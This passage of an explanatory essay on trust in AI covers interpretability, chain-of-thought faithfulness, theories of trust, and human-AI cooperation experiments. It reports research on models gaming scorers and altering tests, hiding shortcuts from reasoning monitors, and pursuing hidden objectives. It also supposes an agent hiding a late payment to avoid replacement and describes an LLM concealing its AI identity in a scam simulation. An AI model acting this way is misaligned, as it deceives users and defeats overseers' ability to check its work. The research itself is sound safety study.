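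People also take length as a sign of quality. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that users overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. Deliberately misleading explanations can also do harm. In an experiment that Valdemar Danry and colleagues published in 2025, people were more likely to believe false headlines when an AI system supported them with false explanations than when it only stated that they were true.

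Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations so often disappoint because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following it, but a list of the words that most influenced a decision usually doesn't help people check whether the decision was right. The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues also gave people something to check, and the contradictions helped because people could notice them without special knowledge of the model.

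### Reading a model's internals

Users see only what a system tells them, but researchers can look inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared first and contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer as predicted.

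The researchers also compared the model's explanation of how it got an answer with what they had found. When it added 36 and 59, one set of patterns estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings probably made a similar mistake, but with the model, researchers could check the explanation of one particular calculation against the calculation itself.

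The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced the patterns through a simplified substitute for the model, which can differ from the original. Nor can we tell from an account of one answer what the model will do with the next question.

Another experiment from 2025 came closer to testing whether a model is trustworthy. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Access clearly helped, but some of that help came from the training data,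 so the result doesn't show how much the teams would have learned from the parameters alone. Another limitation is that the teams knew there was something to find.

### How far does written reasoning reflect what drives a model?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than a model's internal activity, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

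A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing much down, so its written reasoning may be more complete when the task is harder. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued this in 2025. They found that when a problem was too difficult for a model to solve without writing out the steps, the model struggled to hide what it was doing from a monitor that read those steps. Reasoning that a model needs to get the answer is therefore better evidence of what it is doing than an explanation it could have done without.

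Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by altering the test meant to check their work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for planning such shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

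Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the same period. If the number of shortcuts grew by roughly the same amount, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 silent and 89 open, there would have been 126 by the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Someone who counted only the open ones would have reported a 10% improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words a much larger one, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

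In a comparable run where Google had stopped the penalty from applying to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The first run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Workers at the phone factory similarly changed what managers could see but kept using their preferred methods. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training made penalised words less common.

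Written reasoning could become less useful for other reasons. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. A model with that ability could more easily leave out something a monitor was looking for. Some models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a reader can learn less from the steps they do write. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

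### Open to inspection but unfamiliar

Researchers can examine an AI model in ways that would be impossible or wrong with a person, such as altering one part of it to see what changes. A babysitter has a right to privacy and may resent a camera. An AI system may or may not have comparable interests, but it can't stop researchers from inspecting its parameters. It may behave differently if it recognises a test, which makes its behaviour less reliable as evidence, but researchers might be able to detect that recognition by examining its internals.

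Researchers' findings about a model are harder to interpret than facts about a person, because researchers share so little background with the model. A mother who learns that a sitter is angry with his last employer can guess from what she knows about anger that he might complain about that employer, probably won't take it out on her child, and will calm down. An engineer who finds a pattern resembling anger in a model doesn't know whether any of this follows. The engineer labels the pattern based on the situations in which it appeared, and it may lead to something quite different in a situation nobody has tried.

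Engineers have to acquire this background through experiments, strengthening or removing the pattern and seeing what the model does across thousands of cases. They learn a little more from each result about what the pattern means, at least until the company trains a new model. They can also keep one source of evidence out of training, as Google tries to do by not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. A company that trains a model to have harmless-looking internals may get one that looks harmless under inspection whether or not it is.

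## Does trust require a mind on the other side?

Whether trust requires a mind depends on what trust is, and philosophers disagree about that. If trusting someone only means thinking they will probably behave well, people can trust an AI system as easily as they can trust a person. If it means counting on someone's good will, people can trust an AI system only if it can have good will. But having a mind is not enough to make someone trustworthy under any of the main theories.

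Suppose a traveller asks a stranger at a railway station to watch her suitcase, keeps her savings in a bank, and lets an AI agent pay her bills. She depends on all three and could lose something valuable if any of them failed her.

### Five theories of trust

According to the sociologist Diego Gambetta, trusting someone means thinking they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that you would consider cooperating with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a risk-assessment view, because only the odds matter, not the other party's reasons. The usual objection is that this makes trust the same as reliance. A traveller who chained her suitcase to a bench might be surer of keeping it than if a stranger watched it, but few people would say that she trusted the chain more. The theory also has trouble with parents who lend an unreliable teenager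 the car, hoping to make him more responsible. They seem to trust him even though they think he may well let them down.

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that a person's reasons for being reliable matter. On his account, a trustworthy person wants to keep a relationship going and therefore treats the other person's interests as part of his own. Critics give the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He wants the relationship to last and looks after most of their interests, so Hardin would have to count him as trustworthy. The women would probably disagree if they knew his motive, though they could still correctly predict that he would pay them on time. This suggests that Hardin's account explains why some people are reliable but leaves out part of what people want from those they trust.

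Annette Baier thinks the missing part is good will. This explains why people feel betrayed and not just disappointed, since they were counting on someone to care about them, or about what they had entrusted to him. But the traveller can trust a stranger to be decent without supposing that he feels anything for her. People can also count on good will without trusting. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will to get her money, but doesn't trust her. Zac Cogley answers that trusting someone involves believing that they owe you good will, which the trickster doesn't believe. Other philosophers have broadened "good will" to include conscientiousness and ordinary decency. Karen Jones, who once took this approach, later worried that it made the term a "meaningless catchall".

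Katherine Hawley explains trust in terms of commitment instead of good will. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a colleague always brings too much lunch to work and you eat what is left. You rely on her, but you would have no right to feel betrayed if she brought less one day. If the two of you had planned to share lunch and she forgot, you might expect an apology. Hawley thinks a trustworthy person only has to keep her commitments, whatever her motive.

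Andrew Kirton objects to Hawley's account with the case of a sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor was struggling in the water while the officers sat fairly safely in lifeboats, and he trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They followed their duty, and he felt betrayed. Hawley's defenders could answer that the rescuers also had a commitment to save whoever was in most danger. But if commitments are that broad and unspoken, it is harder to tell in advance who has made one.

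C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that people can have in objects. They trust something in this sense when they rely on it without stopping to ask whether it is reliable, as a climber relies on a rope while thinking about the next hold. Nguyen doesn't claim that this is the only kind of trust. Critics can still object that his account leaves out what is special about trusting people, and that people can trust someone they have doubts about. Unquestioning trust is a real risk with AI systems, because people can stop questioning a system out of habit, without evidence that it is reliable.

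Applied to the traveller, the theories give these results:

| Theory | Can she trust the stranger? | Can she trust the bank? | Can she trust the AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetta: good behaviour is likely enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardin: the other party wants the relationship to last | Hardly, since they won't meet again | Yes | Only if the agent has interests of its own |
| Baier: the other party has good will | Only if common decency counts | Only if an organisation can have good will | Only if the agent can care about her or her money |
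| Hawley: the other party has a commitment | Yes, once he agrees to watch the suitcase | Yes | Only if a machine can make a commitment |
| Nguyen: she relies without questioning | Yes, if she stops looking back | Yes | Yes, if she stops checking the payments |

A bank is a useful comparison because it has no feelings, although the people who work there do. Jones wrote in 1996 that people can trust only things that have wills, but she interpreted "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. She also wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". If she was right about firms, a lack of feelings would not by itself make it impossible to trust an AI system. Other philosophers say that trusting a bank is a complicated way of trusting its staff. If so, the comparison doesn't show that people can trust an AI system.

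### Can people only rely on AI?

Many philosophers think that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. They argue that we can trust only what could betray us, that betrayal requires motives or obligations, and that AI systems have neither.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But people feel disappointed rather than betrayed when a lift breaks down or a dog tears up the sofa, and Ryan thinks the same is true of AI. He argues that AI feels nothing, so it doesn't matter to the system that someone is counting on it, and that people can't hold it responsible for neglecting a duty. That leaves only a prediction about its behaviour, which Ryan calls reliance.

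Ryan discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's example of an imaginary robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but Johnny will not drive through a red light and stops Tavani from taking the wheel. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative.

Some versions of the argument define betrayal too narrowly. According to *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), betrayal always involves both self-interest and an intention to harm. But a friend who gets drunk and blurts out your secret may have neither, and Ryan himself says he would feel betrayed in that case. The argument is more convincing if betrayal requires only that the friend should have known better and is to blame. Current AI systems might not meet that condition either.

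Ryan also worries that talking about "trustworthy AI" may lead users to think that a machine cares about them, and companies to blame the machine for harm they should have prevented. He would prefer people to say "reliable AI" and ask whether the companies behind it are trustworthy.

The distinction can also expose inconsistencies in plans for making AI safe. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, define an honest act as one that gives someone reasons to trust the person who does it. They hold that trusting something is a way of treating it as a person, so only something that people can appropriately treat as a person can be honest or dishonest. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be safe partly because it was not an agent and partly because it was honest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that it can't be both, and that Bengio should describe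 it as reliable, like a calculator. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude discusses Claude much as if it were a person. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think this may be a mistake but is at least consistent with calling Claude honest.

### Trusting the developer instead

Someone who accepts Ryan's argument can still trust the people who build an AI system. Tavani and Jeff Buechner went further, arguing that when people use a website like eBay, they trust a whole network, both the people and the software in it. Ryan replies that users trust the company to treat them fairly but merely rely on its algorithms to work.

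The traveller may need to know more than whether the company is trustworthy. Honest and careful developers can still misjudge what their own model will do, since they mostly cannot interpret its inner workings. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for its actions. Ryan thinks companies should be held responsible anyway, as carmakers are, because that will make them more careful. This is a good reason to make the company pay if the agent sends the traveller's rent to the wrong account. But before she hands over her bank details, she also wants to know how likely that mistake is, which depends only partly on the company's good intentions.

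### Different kinds of trust, and different kinds of motive

Another reply to Ryan is that only some kinds of trust need a mind on the other side. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is reliance together with a belief that the other party will come through. Affective trust, the only one of the two that can be betrayed, includes the expectation that they will come through because you are depending on them.

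*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2020), by Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò, proposes a layered account of trust. The simplest layer is a willingness to rely on something without checking up on it. Another is a reasoned belief that it is trustworthy, and the fullest form of trust combines the two. People can trust an AI system in all these ways without supposing that it feels anything. Ryan would say that these are still forms of reliance, so part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "trust".

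The disagreement about motives and obligations matters more. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an artefact can have obligations that come from its function, which may come from its design or from the history that explains why it exists. Similarly, *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines a system's trustworthiness as its ability to uphold commitments people set for it in advance, such as staying above 90% accuracy. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations or commitments. A clock that runs slow falls short of what its makers intended, but nobody thinks it has broken a promise. The first two accounts explain what makes a machine good at its job better than they explain why anyone should feel betrayed by it.

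Motives may be easier to find in a machine than obligations. On a functional account, a motive is whatever steers an agent towards a goal in many situations and leads it to try another way when one fails. It doesn't have to involve feeling. Ryan describes AI as acting on rules that its developers set, and limits his argument to systems built for specific tasks. Neither description fits a language model that can do many kinds of work and whose behaviour nobody wrote down as rules. The model that researchers trained to exploit errors in its scoring system, for example, had something that worked much like a hidden motive.

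This affects what to check. A climber can test a rope by hanging a weight from it, because the rope has no goal that would make it hold the weight and then drop the climber. A system with goals may work well while doing so serves its goals, then fail when those goals conflict with what the user wants. People should therefore assess such a system differently from a rope, even if they refuse to call its failure betrayal.

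### Do people trust AI more if they think it has a mind?

People attribute minds to AI, but this seems to have little to do with how much they trust it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested this on 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and 20 other mental states, such as planning or guilt. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its quality.

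Most participants (57%) thought ChatGPT might be at least slightly conscious, but the average rating was about 22 on a scale from 1 to 100. When the advice disagreed with them, they switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to switch, and if anything slightly less likely (correlation −.10).

The other ratings fell into two groups, which Colombatto and colleagues call intelligence and experience. Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for capacities like memory and reasoning, but 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear. People who thought it was more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who thought it had little capacity for feeling, people who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who thought it had more feelings took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues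 suggest that these participants may have expected an emotional system to be biased or unpredictable.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of .25), but they did not act on its advice more. Had the experiment measured only stated trust, it would have seemed that believing AI is conscious makes people rely on it. But the experiment measured beliefs people already held, so something else about those people could explain the correlations. The questions were also about population figures, and people may care more about whether an AI has feelings when they want advice on a divorce.

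Experiments that change how an AI system seems to people also suggest that they trust it mainly for its apparent competence:

- Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had students and other young adults in Los Angeles talk to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while going from the coldest to the warmest raised it by 0.6. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no clear effect on that.
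- Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video about language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. The companion video led people to attribute more thoughts and feelings to the models, but those who saw it trusted the models' answers less than those who saw the tool video (4.3 against 4.8 out of 7).
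- Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave 2,400 people in six countries more or less humanlike versions of a chatbot. The humanlike version seemed more human but no more intelligent or conscious, and overall, people entrusted no more money to it in a trust game.

The videos do not isolate the effect of seeing the model as having a mind. The tool video explained what language models are good at, which could have raised trust by itself, and people who saw no video fell between the two groups. Still, Chen and colleagues made a model seem to have more of a mind without making people trust its answers more.

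Beliefs about AI minds also depend on how researchers ask about them. In an earlier survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of 1,100 people in ten countries rated a chatbot as conscious after talking to it for about four minutes. But when an open question asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They talked about how the conversation flowed and how fast the chatbot replied. Many of them may not have had a firm opinion about whether it was conscious until they were asked.

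People also do not always notice whether an AI system is competent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently correct chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the correct one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in persuading people. Trust based on apparent competence is therefore well founded only if people can find out when the system is wrong.

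### What if some AI systems did have experiences?

In a survey of 529 people, Stone (2025, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*) found that respondents rated ChatGPT above infants for thinking but below them for experience. Babies clearly have experiences, but nobody thinks a baby can betray its parents. Similarly, an AI system that felt pleasure and pain might still not understand what it owed anyone or be responsible for what it did, so experience alone would not answer Ryan's argument.

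If the system had a mind, that would change what people owe it. Deceiving it in tests, or altering it to see what happens, might wrong it, whereas stretching a rope does not wrong the rope. Trust could also be mutual, because the system would have something to lose if people broke their promises to it.

An AI system with interests of its own would also have a reason to behave well or badly. Suppose the traveller's agent wanted her to keep using it. It might pay every bill on time, as Hardin's theory suggests, but it might also hide a late payment to avoid being replaced. To predict which it would do, she would need to know how much it cared about being replaced, whether it cared about anything else, and how likely she was to find out.

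A confidence trickster is conscious, and understanding his victim's feelings may help him cheat her, while a calculator gets its sums right without feeling anything. Learning that an AI system is conscious should therefore change the traveller's estimate of how it will behave only if she also knows something about how conscious and unconscious systems behave differently. She has that knowledge about people but not about conscious AI systems, and one of them might enjoy winning and feel no guilt.

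Guilt can keep a trustee honest, as in Robert Frank's theory of emotions. But a machine that felt nothing would make the same choice if its training had led it to give the drawbacks of betrayal more weight than the gains, even when nobody was checking. The trustor would need the same evidence about a human trustee as about the machine, namely what they do when they could gain from betrayal.

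## Do people cooperate with AI systems as they do with people?

People tend to cooperate less with a machine than with another person when they meet it once and cannot talk to it. Researchers call this the machine penalty. The penalty is often smaller when people can talk to the machine first, and in some experiments it disappears. It could arise because people expect the machine to cheat them, or because they feel freer to cheat the machine.

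### Two experiments from before chatbots

In 2019, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, separated the effect of what a partner was from the effect of what people believed it was. The study had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. About half played with another person, and the rest with a bot that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the others.

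People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. But those who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whatever the partner really was, which cancelled the bot's advantage. The belief made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third, even when the partners had behaved identically, so people seem to have given a supposed bot less credit for the same moves. The researchers also told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this advice had no effect.

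In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked why people hold back from cooperating with AI systems. Participants played games only once, against either an anonymous person or an AI system designed to play as people do, and predicted what their partner would do.

| Participant's decision | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
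|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustor in a trust game | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trustee in a trust game | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Player in a prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Player in a stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person, but were less than half as likely to reciprocate its trust. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. People cooperated about as often with the AI as with a person in this game, so they were probably not just trying to beat the machine. They exploited the AI when they could gain from it, and in another game those who exploited a kind AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a kind person.

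Trustees were still keen to exploit the AI when the researchers told them that its earnings went to an institution, which would receive less as a result. Such exploitation could also make machines less cooperative. In this trust game, a trustor got 30 points for refusing to trust, 70 if the trustee repaid the trust and nothing otherwise. Trusting earned an average of 52.5 points at the rate people repaid one another, but only about 24 at the rate they repaid the AI. Since that is less than the 30 points for refusing, a program that learned from these encounters would stop trusting people.

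### Language models as partners

People also trusted a language model less than a human in a larger experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). The 2,905 participants played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. That participant received the earnings, so anyone who exploited ChatGPT was taking money from a person. In the trust game, people trusted a human's decision 74% of the time and ChatGPT's 62%. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 56% of the time with a human and 49% with ChatGPT. They also expected less kindness from ChatGPT, whereas Karpus and colleagues had found no such difference.

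When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, they behaved as they did towards a person. They expected other players to use ChatGPT fairly often, so if they had weighed the two possibilities, their behaviour should have fallen between how they treated a person and how they treated ChatGPT. Companies could therefore gain cooperation by leaving customers unsure whether they are dealing with a machine. But as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out, companies could not ask each customer's permission without revealing that they were using a machine.

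That extra cooperation may harm people who don't know they are dealing with an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) simulated a scam in which a criminal builds a relationship with a victim before exploiting it. For a week, participants exchanged messages with a human and with a language model that was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. They trusted the model more than the human, and 46% complied with its request, significantly more than complied with the human's. Their trust was misplaced, since both partners were following a scammer's methods.

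Two experiments from 2026 let people talk to a partner they knew was an AI. In the first, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before each choice. The researchers instructed some AI agents to be selfish, some to help their partner, and some to be fair while slightly favouring themselves. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with humans. They cooperated less with the helpful agents, although those agents always kept their promises and people rated them as more trustworthy than humans.

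Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with the "fair" agents, which occasionally broke a promise. These agents also had different instructions and may have talked differently, so the experiment cannot show that the broken promises helped, and it gives designers no reason to build agents that break them. Karpus and colleagues had suggested that people feel little need to repay a machine because they don't think it gives anything up by cooperating. An agent with some interest in its own score may seem to give something up, which would fit the result for the fair agents.

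In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied 234 people in repeated games, most of them playing against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to the model and 84% when they could chat once before the game. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. With the same opportunities to chat, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the model, though this difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three of the seven games.

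Without chat, many people missed an easy gain from cooperating. With these payoffs, a player choosing between Grim (cooperating until the partner defects, then always defecting) and always defecting should choose Grim if there is at least a 27% chance that the partner is playing it too. The model opened with cooperation in at least 98% of the silent games, but an estimated 40% of participants always defected. That strategy almost disappeared once people could talk to the model. They could learn from its promises how it planned to play, which the rules did not show, and it usually kept those promises.

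When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a human and unconditional cooperation with the model. But there was so little defection that it is hard to say who would have retaliated. The comparisons have other weaknesses. The silent games and the games between humans took place at a different university from the other games, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 with each other. There were no silent games between humans, so the experiment cannot show whether a machine penalty existed before people talked.

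The results are easier to reconcile if guilt and self-interest affect cooperation separately. A person who feels no guilt about cheating a machine still has a selfish reason to cooperate if the same machine will respond in the next round. GPT-5.2 responded in this way, while the helpful agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues never did. But retaliation is not a complete explanation, because the bot in the 2019 experiment also punished defection and people still cooperated with it less. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of the field by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), concludes that AI neither consistently weakens nor consistently strengthens cooperation.

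### When people know exactly what the machine will do

*Facing the Grim Truth* removed all doubt about what the partner would do. One hundred students in California played 24 repeated games against a program that they knew would follow Grim. Before each choice, the screen showed the program's next move. Cooperating earned 75 points a round. Defecting earned 120 once and 30 in every round after that, so cooperation was the better choice only if the chance of another round was above one half.

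The share of students who cooperated in the first round rose from 9.5% when the chance of another round was one in ten to 76% when it was seven in ten. The students responded to this chance much more strongly than people usually do when playing one another. The students had little reason to care about the program's score, so self-interest alone can produce a good deal of cooperation with a machine that is predictable and retaliates.

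Still, only 65% of the students' choices were the best ones, and only two students played perfectly throughout. When the chance of another round was seven in ten, about a quarter defected at once, even though they could expect 190 points from doing so and 250 from always cooperating. More than half cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which was useless because Grim never cooperates again after a defection. Others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round. Students who did better on a reasoning test made the first mistake less often but tried to guess the last round more often.

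Some of the defection in other experiments may therefore come from people misjudging what is good for them, rather than from distrust or a willingness to exploit. People who make this mistake would not cooperate fully even with a completely predictable partner.

### How language models play

Language models have also played these games, and the results differ a lot between models. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four other models that are now several generations old. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. It resumed cooperating when the researchers told it that players sometimes make mistakes.

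In another game, both players gained by choosing the same option, but each preferred a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played an opponent that took turns, it kept choosing its own favourite, although by the fifth round it could correctly predict what the opponent would do. It started taking turns only when the researchers made it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. A model that can predict what a partner will do may therefore not use that prediction when it chooses.

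GPT-5.2 was more cooperative in the games Anwar and Georgalos studied. It rarely defected first, and its play most closely matched tit-for-tat. But it punished defection for longer than people did, so some of the earlier model's unforgiving behaviour may remain.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured 20 models' priors about how much money trustees return in a trust game. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share of the money the next trustee would return. They used the answer to generate five new exchanges, showed the model those, and repeated this 30 times. Five exchanges carry little information, so the starting data gradually lose their influence and the answers drift towards the model's prior.

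People return about 37% on average, and GPT-4.1's assumptions came closest to this. GPT-5.2 assumed that trustees would return less. Yan and colleagues asked the model to play a researcher predicting what someone else would do, though they describe the result as a measure of the model's own trustworthiness. They found that GPT-4.1's assumptions helped to predict its own choices as a trustee, with a correlation of .82, but a calculation that started with no particular assumption did almost as well, at .79.

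GPT-5.2 made pessimistic predictions about trustees in one experiment and nearly always opened with cooperation in another. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only the first result might have expected GPT-5.2 to play with suspicion in the second experiment.

### From games to other conduct

Researchers can use games to see what a model does under incentives they control, and they can run the same test on many models thousands of times. Watching a model play is better evidence of whether it cooperates than asking it. Games can also reveal differences that users would miss. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies played competitive games in increasingly similar ways but still differed in how much they cooperated. A business that switched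 from one company's model to another's might notice no change in an auction but get very different results in a joint venture.

But the story told around a game can dramatically alter a model's strategy even when the payoffs stay the same, according to earlier research cited in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025). *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites evidence that wording can matter as much as which model is playing. If a model cooperates when the prompt mentions a game between friends and defects when it mentions a business deal, a company can't tell from either result alone how the model will treat its suppliers.

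The points are also worth nothing to the model. Experimenters pay human players to give them a real reason to betray one another. A model may pursue a high score because the prompt instructs it to, or it may imitate how people play in its training texts. Either way, we don't learn what it would do if betrayal served a goal it had acquired in training.

Most ordinary work is also unlike a game. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* notes that trust games reduce trust to a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs. An AI agent that handles a company's invoices might find an overpayment that the customer hasn't noticed, with no payoff table or instruction to identify this as a test of honesty. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most game experiments also used models without the tools and added reasoning that such agents have. No one has tested whether cooperative play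 carries over to conversations with real money at stake. A game can more easily disprove a claim, such as that a model always keeps its promises, than show that the model will be honest at work.

### Fear of betrayal by a machine

If people dislike being betrayed more than they dislike bad luck, they may be warier of an AI system that seems to make its own choices. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* offers a theory that people's trust depends mainly on a system's designer when the system seems to have little agency, but that they hold the system itself responsible when it seems to think and plan, and expect its failure to feel more like betrayal. On this theory, giving a self-driving car a name and a friendly voice could make people like it more but also make them less willing to ride in it.

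The trust game that Karpus and colleagues used shows how large the effect could be. A trustor who cares only about points should trust if the chance of repayment is above 3/7, or about 43%. If betrayal also felt as bad as losing another 30 points, the chance would have to be at least 60%. A system that repays half the time would then be worth trusting if it seemed like a tool but not if it seemed like a person.

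There is little direct evidence for the theory. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' six-country experiment, participants did not give more money overall to a more humanlike chatbot. Liking and fear of betrayal could have cancelled out, or equally, neither could have had much effect. Researchers could test the theory by asking people for the lowest chance of repayment they would accept from a person, a humanlike AI, a plain program and a lottery, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser did for people and lotteries. Experiments on betrayal by people have produced conflicting results, so the effect might not appear with machines.

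### Letting a machine do the cheating

People who deal with an AI agent often also need to trust the person who gave it instructions, and delegation can make that person less honest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had people report die rolls for money, either themselves or through a machine. When people could give the machine a vague goal, such as making a profit, they could benefit from a lie without asking for one, and they cheated more than when they had to spell out what it should report.

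Yasseri and colleagues cite this research as evidence that a machine may carry out dishonest instructions that a human assistant would refuse. Suppose 100 managers want to overstate their expenses. If half of human bookkeepers would refuse but only one in ten AI systems would, replacing the bookkeepers with AI raises the number of false reports from 50 to 90, even though the managers are no more dishonest. Companies can reduce this risk by training models to refuse, but a vague instruction may contain little that is clearly objectionable.

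Delegation can make people behave worse, but Yasseri and colleagues also cite evidence that it can encourage generosity in some conditions. A person who has to decide in advance how an agent should treat everyone may choose a fairer rule than he would follow when tempted. The agent's instructions are what matter to the other party, who usually cannot see them.

### Saying one thing and doing another

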